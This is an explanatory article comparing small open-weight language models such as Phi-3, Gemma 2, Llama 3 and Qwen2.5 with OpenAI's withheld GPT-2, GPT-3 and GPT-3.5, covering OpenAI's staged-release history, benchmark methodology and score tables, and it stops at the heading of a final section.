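# Small open language models that overtook GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and what this says about earlier restraint

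## Three models held back and the small models opened later

Between 2019 and 2022 OpenAI built three language models that it did not at first release in full. It held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It never published GPT-3 (2020) or GPT-3.5 (2022), and customers used them through OpenAI's servers. Since 2023 other developers have published complete models that anyone can download, some a small fraction of GPT-3's size, that equal or beat OpenAI's three models on many tests.

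Google's Gemma 2 2B, released in July 2024, has about 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, Google's post announcing the model, that it ranked above every version of GPT-3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one.

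The later release of stronger open models makes OpenAI's earlier caution hard to judge. If the danger was real, the developers who gave those models away should have been held responsible for it, and if it was not, OpenAI kept useful tools from people for no good reason. The delay may also have been worthwhile even though it could not last.

### Weights, tokens and access

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers also measure training text in tokens, now usually in trillions. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

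A model's weights are its full set of trained parameters. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on their own hardware, train it further on new text (fine-tuning) and often remove the developer's safeguards. An open-weight model, or open model for short, is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and even if the developer hasn't published the training text or training code.

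An API-only model stays on the developer's servers, and other people's software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer can therefore log or refuse any request, or cut the sender off. In a comment to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that if the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI sells API access, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the mechanism works as it describes.

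### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of text, taken from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It could write a page or more of coherent prose from a short opening, which was new, but it was unreliable. Even on topics common in its training text, such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, and it sometimes wrote of fires burning under water.

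OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warning that the model could be used to generate misleading news articles, impersonate people online, and automate abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing. It therefore released only a much smaller version, with the code to run it and a technical paper, and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

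OpenAI did not expect to keep the capability to itself, though. When it announced GPT-2, it wrote that some researchers could already reproduce the model, and that its release strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. So the fair test of the decision is whether those extra months were useful, not whether others caught up.

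Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. The next day, Howard (2019) noted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that AI researchers usually share trained models very openly, and that academics who work on language had reacted mostly with hostility. Some of them accused OpenAI of seeking press coverage. Six months later, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that people were still split over whether the decision was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

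In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing successively larger versions of a model and pausing to study each one and watch for misuse. It released GPT-2 in four sizes, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. These are OpenAI's corrected figures, as its first counts for the smaller versions were slightly off. In May it also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research.

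OpenAI said it based the May stage on how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much work a human still had to do, how soon others would replicate and publish something similar, what actual use it could observe, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It judged the medium model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and believed that many groups could already train an equivalent model.

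By August the evidence was mixed. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size model. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, to imitate how a propaganda operation would work. OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious. It also thought that a detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful, and the methods it knew of reached the low to mid 90s.

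Three months later OpenAI released the full model anyway, and it gave several reasons. The Cornell team had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale, and the full model scored 6.91, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Publishing the weights would help people building detectors. Other developers had also released larger models since August, so OpenAI was continuing its staged release mainly to give the field one complete example of the process.

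None of this showed that the model was harmless. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and concluded that extremist groups could do so too. OpenAI reported this in the same post and went ahead with the release.

The credibility argument also has a weakness that later release decisions share. The full model beat the 774-million-parameter version by only 0.19 points, but it beat the 355-million-parameter version by 0.84, a gap that OpenAI called significant. A developer who compares each stage only with the one before can miss a large total increase made up of small steps.

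### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as services

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and OpenAI did not try a staged release of its weights. Instead, it opened an API on 11 June 2020. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, many of the models were so large that they took a lot of expertise to deploy and were expensive to run, so hardly anyone except larger companies could have used the weights. Third, releasing through an API "feels inherently safer", because OpenAI could respond to misuse by adjusting access, whereas it could not recall published weights.

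OpenAI said its worry with GPT-2 had been malicious use, which is hard to prevent once the weights are public, whereas with the API it could approve each customer and each use. It began with a private test group and reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended and risky the application was and who its end users were. It promised to cut off anyone who used the system for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

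OpenAI had mixed motives for holding back GPT-3, while its motives for holding back GPT-2 were much less obviously mixed. Only one of its three reasons for GPT-3 concerns misuse, and it listed money first. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered, or whether OpenAI would have published GPT-3 had it been cheap to run and impossible to sell. OpenAI (2020) announced in September 2020 that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, so the API was not quite the only way to use the model. After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another general-purpose language model until August 2025, when it released two called gpt-oss, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

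The name GPT-3.5 covers a series of models. OpenAI has removed the index of them it once kept for researchers, but *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, an answer on the Microsoft Learn help forum, reproduces its list of three. The first, code-davinci-002, was a base model suited to completing computer code. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on top of it to follow instructions, and text-davinci-003 was an improved version of that. ChatGPT began as a fine-tuned model from the same series. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 and labelled its versions by month and day, as 0301, 0613, 1106 and 0125.

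These versions perform differently. The OpenAI researcher Jan Leike, quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, described text-davinci-003 as scoring higher on human preference "without being fundamentally more capable" than the underlying model. A version can therefore win more votes from users without doing much better on an exam. The research group Epoch AI, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index, gives the June version a score of 106 (*GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)*) and the November version 117 (*GPT-3.5 Turbo*). The uncertainty range for the November score is 106 to 122, so the true gap may be anywhere from zero to sizeable.

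Every comparison with GPT-3.5 therefore has to specify the version, and developers have used different ones. Microsoft compared its small Phi-3 models with version 1106, while Google compared its smallest Gemma 2 model with version 0613 when it reported Chatbot Arena ratings.

It is also too late to rerun most of these comparisons. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown dates. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 and the three early GPT-3.5 models in January 2024. Version 0613 of GPT-3.5 Turbo followed in September 2024, version 1106 on 28 September 2026 and the last, 0125, on 23 October 2026. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but ordinary researchers can no longer query GPT-3.5. Anyone can still test the open models, because copies remain on thousands of disks. For the withheld models, little is left but the published scores, and nobody can now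 check those for mistakes by repeating the tests.

### Five small models

Much of the evidence comes from five models from 2024: Phi-3-mini from Microsoft, Llama 3 8B from Meta, two Gemma 2 models from Google DeepMind, and Qwen2.5 7B from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | MIT |
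| Llama 3 8B | 18 April 2024 | 8 billion | over 15 trillion | Meta Llama 3 Community License |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 9.2 billion | 8 trillion | Gemma Terms of Use |
| Gemma 2 2B | 31 July 2024 | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | Gemma Terms of Use |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 September 2024 | 7.6 billion | up to 18 trillion | Apache 2.0 |

The sizes and token counts are the developers' own figures, from Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Meta's download page for Llama 3, the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) and the Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The Qwen team wrote that it had increased its training data from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens for the family as a whole, so the 7B model was trained on at most 18 trillion. The release date for Qwen2.5 comes from Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B*, its entry on the largest model in the family.

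Model names are a rough guide to size. Gemma 2 "2B" has 2.6 billion parameters, or about 2 billion without the roughly 590 million that only represent its unusually large vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

Models described as open can have quite different licences. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use. Alibaba put most of the Qwen2.5 family under Apache 2.0, as Alibaba Cloud noted at the launch, but released the 3B and 72B versions under more restrictive terms. Meta lets people use and modify Llama 3 free of charge, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta also forbids using Llama 3's output to improve a rival language model.

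Meta also attaches an acceptable use policy, which forbids users from generating disinformation, spam or fake reviews and from impersonating people without consent. These are close to the harms for which OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the files. But Meta cannot see what happens on a stranger's computer or turn the model off there. OpenAI's rules for the GPT-3 API covered much the same conduct, and OpenAI could enforce them by refusing further requests.

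### Two meanings of small

All five models are larger than GPT-2. Even Gemma 2 2B has about 1.7 times as many parameters as the full model that OpenAI held back, and Gemma 2 9B has about six times as many. The meaning of "small" has changed since 2019, when OpenAI used the word for its 124-million-parameter version and described the 1.5-billion-parameter one as large-scale. Five years later, Microsoft's Phi-3 researchers described GPT-2 as having "a mere billion parameters" and presented their own model, two and a half times GPT-2's size, as small enough for a phone.

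GPT-3 has 19 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, 46 times as many as Phi-3-mini and 67 times as many as Gemma 2 2B. The ratios for GPT-3.5 are unknown because OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models.

Small models have therefore beaten withheld ones in two ways. Phi-3-mini is larger than GPT-2 and was trained on far more text, so its higher scores are unsurprising. But it matches GPT-3 with a fraction of the parameters, so only comparisons with GPT-3 and its successors are evidence of greater efficiency. The GPT-2 comparison still matters for the question of restraint, because OpenAI worried about what GPT-2 could write, and a model that writes better raises that worry at least as strongly, whatever its size.

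Size matters to the argument in another way, through hardware. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all its weights in fast memory, and the amount needed is simple to work out:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take 350 gigabytes. The Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip on which Meta trained Llama 3, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so GPT-3 would need five of them just to store its parameters. Phi-3-mini at the same precision takes 7.6 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

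Quantisation shrinks the model further by rounding each parameter to one of a few values so that it takes fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, Phi-3-mini needs 3.8 billion × 0.5 = 1.9 billion bytes. This matches the figure of about 1.8 gigabytes in Microsoft's report, which uses the slightly larger gigabyte of computer memory. Microsoft's researchers ran this version on an iPhone 14 with an A16 chip and no network connection. It produced more than 12 tokens a second, faster than most people read. The same compression would bring GPT-3 down to about 88 gigabytes, still too much for a single H100.

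The Gemma Team compares models by their total parameters because total memory often decides whether people can run an open model on ordinary devices. When Meta (2024) launched Llama 3, it wrote that a larger model can reach the same quality with less training, but that people generally prefer the smaller one because it runs much more efficiently.

If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in the summer of 2020, few people without access to a rack of data-centre chips could have run them, as its second reason for the API implied. The size of the file would have shut out most hobbyists, small firms and petty spammers. Phi-3-mini runs on a recent phone or laptop, so these groups could use its weights when they were released.

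## What the developers' own benchmark tables show

Developers who release a language model usually publish its scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, beside those of rival models. They can choose tests and rivals that make their model look good. But outsiders can rerun the tests on an open model, so a false score would be easy to expose.

In these tables, small open models outscore GPT-2 and GPT-3 on most tests. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters score about the same as GPT-3.5 or slightly higher, while Phi-3-mini scores slightly lower. Every small model that Microsoft tested on trivia scored far below GPT-3.5 on those questions.

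### Four tests

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. A question in its style would be "Which organ produces insulin: the liver, the pancreas, the kidney or the spleen?" Random guessing would give a score of about 25%.

HellaSwag tests everyday common sense by asking the model to pick the most plausible of four continuations of a scene. In an example from *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), the scene is "A woman sits at a piano" and the right continuation is "She sets her fingers on the keys."

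GSM8K consists of school maths word problems, such as "Maya buys four boxes of 12 pens and gives away 15 pens. How many does she have left?" The model must produce the number itself (33), so guessing scores almost nothing. Testers usually let the model write out its working first.

TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, such as "Which country won the first football World Cup?" The questions come without answer choices, so a model without a search engine has to have learned the answer (Uruguay) in training.

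### Why the same model gets different scores

In HellaSwag the model doesn't have to write anything. The test program works out how probable the model finds each of the four endings and takes the most probable one as its answer. There are two common ways to do this:

raw score = log P(first token) + log P(second token) + …

normalised score = raw score ÷ length of the ending

Raw scoring favours short endings because each extra token lowers the score, and normalised scoring corrects for this. The choice can change a model's score by more than 10 percentage points. According to the notes in *hellaswag_eval.py*, a public script for running the test, the full GPT-2 scores 40.0% raw and 50.9% normalised in the most widely used test program, maintained by the research group EleutherAI. The script itself gives 38.4% and 48.9%. EleutherAI found a similar gap for a model with 2.7 billion parameters,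 which scored 42.7% raw and 55.8% normalised.

Testers also differ in how many worked examples ("shots") they put before each question. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), by Microsoft and Nvidia researchers, lists GPT-3's scores. On WinoGrande, where a model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to, GPT-3 scored 70.2% with no examples, 73.2% with one and 77.7% with several. On HellaSwag the examples made almost no difference (78.9% with none, 79.3% with several).

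Together, these choices can change a model's score substantially. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B a score of 67.9% on HellaSwag, with ten examples. *SmolLM2* (2025), from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, reports 66.4% for the same model with no examples. The *Xmodel-2 Technical Report* (2024) reports 50.2%, with no examples and raw scoring. Mistral 7B, a French open model from 2023, scored 83.3% in the Qwen team's tests and 58.5% in Microsoft's.

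Testers can score a model on MMLU by showing it four lettered options and checking which letter it picks, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the text of each answer (the cloze format). Small models have often struggled with the letter format. Hugging Face's researchers found that their 1.7-billion-parameter model beat random guessing in that format after 8 trillion tokens of training, which they considered unusual for its size.

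Scores also depend on whether the testers use a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or a chat version, which has been further trained to answer questions. Google's GSM8K figure for Gemma 2 9B is 68.6%, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The Qwen team reports 70.7% for the base model and 76.7% for the chat version, and Microsoft reports 84.9%.

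MMLU scores vary less between papers. Llama 2 7B, Meta's small model from 2023, scores 46.1% in *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) and 45.3% in a Microsoft paper. Mistral 7B scores 64.2% in the Qwen team's tests and 61.7% in Microsoft's. Even the Qwen team's own results for Qwen2-0.5B differ, with 45.4% in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) and 44.3% in the team's next report.

Luck adds a smaller error. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is about √(p(1−p)/n). This is 0.4 points for a score of 70% on MMLU's 14,000 questions, and 1.1 points for 80% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions. A one-point gap on MMLU between two tables could therefore come entirely from the test set-up and luck. Comparisons are most reliable when one team tested both models in the same way.

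### Models smaller than GPT-2

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) compares the full GPT-2 with several open models that have about 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2. The researchers worked at Microsoft and had built one of these models, phi-1.5. They tested the models with EleutherAI's program and gave them no worked examples. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

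| Test | GPT-2 (1.5B) | OPT-1.3B | Falcon-RW-1.3B | phi-1.5 (1.3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 40.0 | 41.5 | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| WinoGrande | 58.3 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 73.4 |
| PIQA (practical know-how) | 70.5 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 58.3 | 57.0 | 63.3 | 75.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25.0 | 23.2 | 28.2 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K | below 3 | below 3 | below 3 | 40.2 |
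| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.1 |

OPT-1.3B, which Meta released in 2022, scores roughly the same as GPT-2, so a newer model of this size is not automatically better. Falcon-RW-1.3B was trained on ordinary web text and beat GPT-2 by 1 to 7 points on all eight common-sense and language tests in the paper. Phi-1.5 beat GPT-2 by 6 to 19 points on the same tests. Phi-1.5 got its maths score by writing small programs to do the sums, so that score is less impressive than it looks.

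Hugging Face's *SmolLM2* page gives SmolLM2-135M, a model 11 times smaller than the full GPT-2, 42.1% on HellaSwag. This looks better than the full GPT-2's 40.0%, but the comparison is misleading because 40.0% is a raw score. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports 43.0% for SmolLM2-135M and 31.4% for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Those scores are almost certainly normalised, since the smallest GPT-2 gets 31.1% in EleutherAI's program with normalised scoring and 28.9% with raw scoring. The full GPT-2 gets about 50% with normalised scoring, well ahead of SmolLM2-135M.

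SmolLM2-135M is much better than the GPT-2 of its own size, averaging 49.2% against 39.5% over the six tests in that comparison. It doesn't match the full GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back. On WinoGrande, where guessing gets 50%, it scored 52.5%, compared with 58.3% for the full GPT-2 in Microsoft's test. However, it is level with the full GPT-2 or slightly ahead on the ARC science questions. It got only 4.1% on TriviaQA and 1.4% on GSM8K.

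Qwen2.5-0.5B has about a third of GPT-2's parameters but easily beats it on tests of math, coding and academic knowledge. The Qwen team reports 41.6% on GSM8K and 30.5% on HumanEval, where GPT-2 scored next to nothing. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 47.5%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced that test, reports only 32.4% for GPT-2, even after training on other question-answering data. The two models are close on tests of everyday language. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 52.1% on HellaSwag, about a point above GPT-2's best figure, and 56.3% on WinoGrande, two points below GPT-2, although the Qwen team gave its model worked examples.

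That weakens the comparison as evidence about restraint. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write convincing prose, and none of these tests requires a model to write a page of it. HellaSwag comes closest, since it tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation, but the smallest models have gained least on it. Microsoft's results for 1.3-billion-parameter models are better evidence that a model smaller than GPT-2 overtook it at handling ordinary language.

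### GPT-3 on MMLU and elsewhere

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU when the exam came out in 2020. The three smaller versions that OpenAI offered through its API, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing.

Three years later Llama 2 7B, about the size of the middle one of those versions, scored 45.3% or 46.1%. That was roughly level with the full GPT-3, which is 25 times as large. In 2024 Llama 3 8B scored 66.6% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 74.2% in the Qwen team's tests.

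The smallest models in these tables to pass GPT-3 on MMLU have about half a billion parameters, about 1/350 as many as GPT-3. Qwen2-0.5B beat GPT-3 by 0.4 or 1.5 points, depending on which of the Qwen team's reports is used, which is too little to count as a clear win. Qwen2.5-0.5B's lead of 3.6 points is more convincing. SmolLM2-135M, with 31.5% in the cloze format, scores well below GPT-3.

On HellaSwag, by contrast, the smallest models trail GPT-3, which scored 79.3%. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 52.1%, and Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B both score 74.6%. In the Qwen team's table, models beat GPT-3 only from around 7 billion parameters, with Qwen2.5 7B at 80.2%, Gemma 2 9B at 81.9% and Llama 3 8B at 82.1%. On WinoGrande, GPT-3's 77.7% is ahead of Qwen2.5 7B (75.9%) and about level with Llama 3 8B (77.4%), but Gemma 2 9B beats it with 79.5%.

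The smallest model that beats GPT-3 has between half a billion and about nine billion parameters, depending on the test. Quoting only the MMLU result would exaggerate the shrinkage more than tenfold. Even on HellaSwag, a model matched GPT-3 with about a twentieth of its parameters.

### GPT-3.5 in Microsoft's table

The *Phi-3 Technical Report* has the best developer evidence on GPT-3.5. Microsoft's researchers tested Phi-3-mini and the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3-small alongside several rivals and version 1106 of GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the same internal test program and the same prompts. They set each model to always choose its most probable next token, which removes randomness from the answers.

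Microsoft's researchers wrote that they had not tuned their test program for their own models. For example, they found that putting two hash marks before each question raised Phi-3-mini's scores on many tests, but they left the marks out. That's reassuring, though an untuned prompt can still suit one model better than another. Mistral 7B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag in Microsoft's tests, 25 points below the Qwen team's figure, which suggests that Microsoft's program gives some rivals scores that are too low.

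The table below gives Microsoft's percentages, with one correction to the TruthfulQA figure for GPT-3.5.

| Test | What it asks for | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Phi-3-small (7B) | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam answers | 68.8 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 71.4 |
| HellaSwag | likely continuations | 76.7 | 77.0 | 71.1 | 78.8 |
| ANLI | whether a statement follows from a text | 52.8 | 58.1 | 57.3 | 58.1 |
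| GSM8K | school maths | 82.5 | 89.6 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| MATH | competition maths | 41.3 | 34.6 | 28.2 | 45.3 |
| MedQA | medical exam answers | 53.8 | 65.4 | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| AGIEval | answers from exams set for people | 37.5 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 48.4 |
| TriviaQA | quiz facts | 64.0 | 58.1 | 67.7 | 85.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 84.9 | 90.7 | 82.8 | 87.4 |
| ARC-Easy | school science | 94.6 | 97.0 | 93.4 | 96.3 |
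| PIQA | practical know-how | 84.2 | 86.9 | 75.7 | 86.6 |
| SocialIQA | social common sense | 76.6 | 79.2 | 73.9 | 68.3 |
| BigBench-Hard | reasoning puzzles | 71.7 | 79.1 | 51.5 | 68.3 |
| WinoGrande | what a word refers to | 70.8 | 81.5 | 65.0 | 68.8 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 83.2 | 88.0 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| BoolQ | yes or no about a passage | 77.2 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 80.2 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 79.6 |
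| TruthfulQA | avoiding popular errors | 65.0 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | short Python programs | 58.5 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| MBPP | basic Python programs | 70.0 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 77.8 |
| Average | | 69.7 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 72.9 |

Microsoft's report gives GPT-3.5's average as 72.8, but the twenty scores it lists for the model average 73.8. The averages for the three small models are right to within a tenth of a point. The mistake is almost certainly in the TruthfulQA row, where the report lists GPT-3.5's score as 85.8, which is identical to its TriviaQA score and more than ten points above any other model in the row. Two other Microsoft pages, the model card *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct* and the catalogue entry *Phi-3-mini instruct (4k)*, give 67.7. With that figure the average becomes 72.9, which matches the printed one apart from rounding. The model card's GPT-3.5 average, 70.4 over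 a slightly different set of 18 tests, is also correct only if the TruthfulQA score is 67.7.

The error changes which model leads. Going by the printed rows, GPT-3.5 leads Phi-3-small by 0.1 points. With the correction, Phi-3-small leads by 0.8 points, and it wins 13 of the 20 tests, ties one and loses six. A lead of less than a point over 20 unequal tests is close to a draw, but it means a model with 7 billion parameters had matched a system that OpenAI was still selling.

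Phi-3-mini scores about three points below GPT-3.5 on average and beats it on only five tests: GSM8K, SocialIQA, BigBench-Hard, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA. Llama 3 8B scores more than five points below GPT-3.5 on average and beats it on two tests, SocialIQA and BoolQ.

Microsoft wrote in its summary that Phi-3-mini "rivals" GPT-3.5, citing its MMLU score and its 8.38 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where another model grades written answers in a two-round conversation. GPT-3.5 scored 8.35 on MT-Bench, effectively the same. "Rivals" is fair for the whole table if it means coming close.

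Phi-3-mini's clearest win, 82.5 against 78.1 on GSM8K, is a gap of nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. But developers now train directly for this kind of problem. Hugging Face's researchers added problems derived from GSM8K's training set to SmolLM2's data, and noted that such problems had become common in recent training mixtures. This is legitimate because the test questions are separate, but it makes a high GSM8K score weaker evidence of general ability than when the test was new. Independent testers would have to check whether some models also saw the test questions themselves.

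### Factual knowledge and the choice of tests

The largest gap in Microsoft's table is on TriviaQA, where GPT-3.5 answered 85.8% of the questions correctly, Phi-3-mini 64.0% and Phi-3-small 58.1%. Mistral 7B scored 75.2%, 11 points above Phi-3-mini, although it trails Phi-3-mini by about 11 points on average. Microsoft's researchers explained that a model of Phi-3-mini's size is too small to store many facts, and suggested connecting it to a search engine. In their example, Phi-3-mini answered a question about the 2026 Winter Olympics incorrectly by itself and correctly with search results.

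TriviaQA is only one of the twenty tests, so it has little effect on the average score. Without it, GPT-3.5's lead over Phi-3-mini shrinks from 3.2 points to 2.2, and Phi-3-small's lead over GPT-3.5 grows from 0.8 to 2.3. If the table had included five trivia tests, GPT-3.5 would have been comfortably ahead of both Phi-3 models.

In June 2024 Microsoft released an improved Phi-3-mini, which scored 70.9 on MMLU, half a point behind GPT-3.5. Across the 18 tests on its model card, it averaged 67.6, against 70.4 for GPT-3.5. The card also groups results from 100 public datasets into eight categories.

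| Category | Phi-3-mini (June 2024) | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular combined exams | 61.1 | 59.9 | 67.0 |
| Reasoning | 70.8 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| Language understanding | 60.5 | 63.2 | 67.7 |
| Code | 60.7 | 56.4 | 70.4 |
| Maths | 50.6 | 41.1 | 52.8 |
| Factual knowledge | 38.4 | 43.1 | 63.4 |
| Languages other than English | 56.7 | 66.6 | 71.0 |
| Robustness | 61.1 | 64.5 | 69.3 |

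GPT-3.5 leads in all eight comparisons. Phi-3-mini is within about two points on reasoning and maths, but 25 points behind on factual knowledge and 14 behind in languages other than English. Microsoft published these figures even though they were unfavourable to its own model, which makes them more believable than most developer tables. They suggest that the well-known tests developers watch most closely made Phi-3-mini look closer to GPT-3.5 than it was.

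### Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B

Microsoft later added a table to the same report that includes Gemma 2 9B but not GPT-3.5. Thirteen of its tests have the same name and number of worked examples as in the earlier table. Gemma 2 9B scores higher than GPT-3.5 on nine of them, including GSM8K (84.9 against 78.1), MATH (50.9 against 45.3) and HellaSwag (80.9 against 78.8). It scores lower on the other four, including MMLU by 0.1 points (71.3 against 71.4) and MBPP by 8.5 points.

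The comparison is imperfect because the researchers may have changed the evaluation program between the two tables. Mistral 7B's HellaSwag score rises from 58.5 in the earlier table to 71.6 in the later one, although the later score may come from a newer version of the model. The later table has no TriviaQA row, so it doesn't show whether Gemma 2 9B closed the gap in factual knowledge.

In the Qwen team's own tests, the Qwen2.5 7B base model scored 74.2 on MMLU, 85.4 on GSM8K and 49.8 on MATH, and the chat version scored 91.6 on GSM8K and 75.5 on MATH. Microsoft's tests, which did not include Qwen2.5 7B, gave GPT-3.5 scores of 71.4 on MMLU, 78.1 on GSM8K and 45.3 on MATH. The base model's 2.8-point lead on MMLU is only weak evidence that it is better, because it is about as large as the differences between test set-ups. The chat version's 30-point lead on MATH is far too large to be explained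 by those differences.

The two sets of figures can't be compared on some tests. Qwen2.5 7B scores 63.7 on ARC-Challenge, which would put it 24 points behind GPT-3.5. But the Qwen team also gives Gemma 2 9B 68.2 on that test, while Microsoft gives it 89.8. The two teams evidently asked the questions differently or tested different versions of the model.

Later models are smaller still. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists an MMLU score of 70.7 for Mistral's Ministral 3 3B, from December 2025, which is less than a point below GPT-3.5. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 76.1. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* announcement lists 37.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B. In 2024 the Qwen team reported 35.4 for Llama 3 8B, a model ten times larger, though they used a different set-up and a version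 without chat training.

### Which small model passed which withheld model

The table lists one open model with fewer than 10 billion parameters for each test. "Same set-up" means that one team ran both models in the same program for one table.

| Withheld model | Test | Its score | Small model that passed it | Score | Same set-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | HellaSwag | 40.0 | phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 47.6 | yes |
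| GPT-2 (1.5B) | ARC-Challenge | 25.0 | phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 44.4 | yes |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | GSM8K | below 3 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6 | no |
| GPT-3 (175B) | MMLU | 43.9 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.5 | no |
| GPT-3 (175B) | HellaSwag | 79.3 | Qwen2.5 7B | 80.2 | no |
| GPT-3 (175B) | WinoGrande | 77.7 | Gemma 2 9B | 79.5 | no |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | MMLU | 71.4 | Phi-3-small (7B) | 75.7 | yes |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | GSM8K | 78.1 | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 82.5 | yes |
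| GPT-3.5 (1106) | Microsoft's 20-test average | 72.9 | Phi-3-small (7B) | 73.7 | yes |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | HellaSwag | 78.8 | Gemma 2 9B | 80.9 | two Microsoft tables |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | HumanEval | 62.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5 | two Microsoft tables |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | TriviaQA | 85.8 | none (Mistral 7B came closest) | 75.2 | yes |

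## What independent tests and users' votes show

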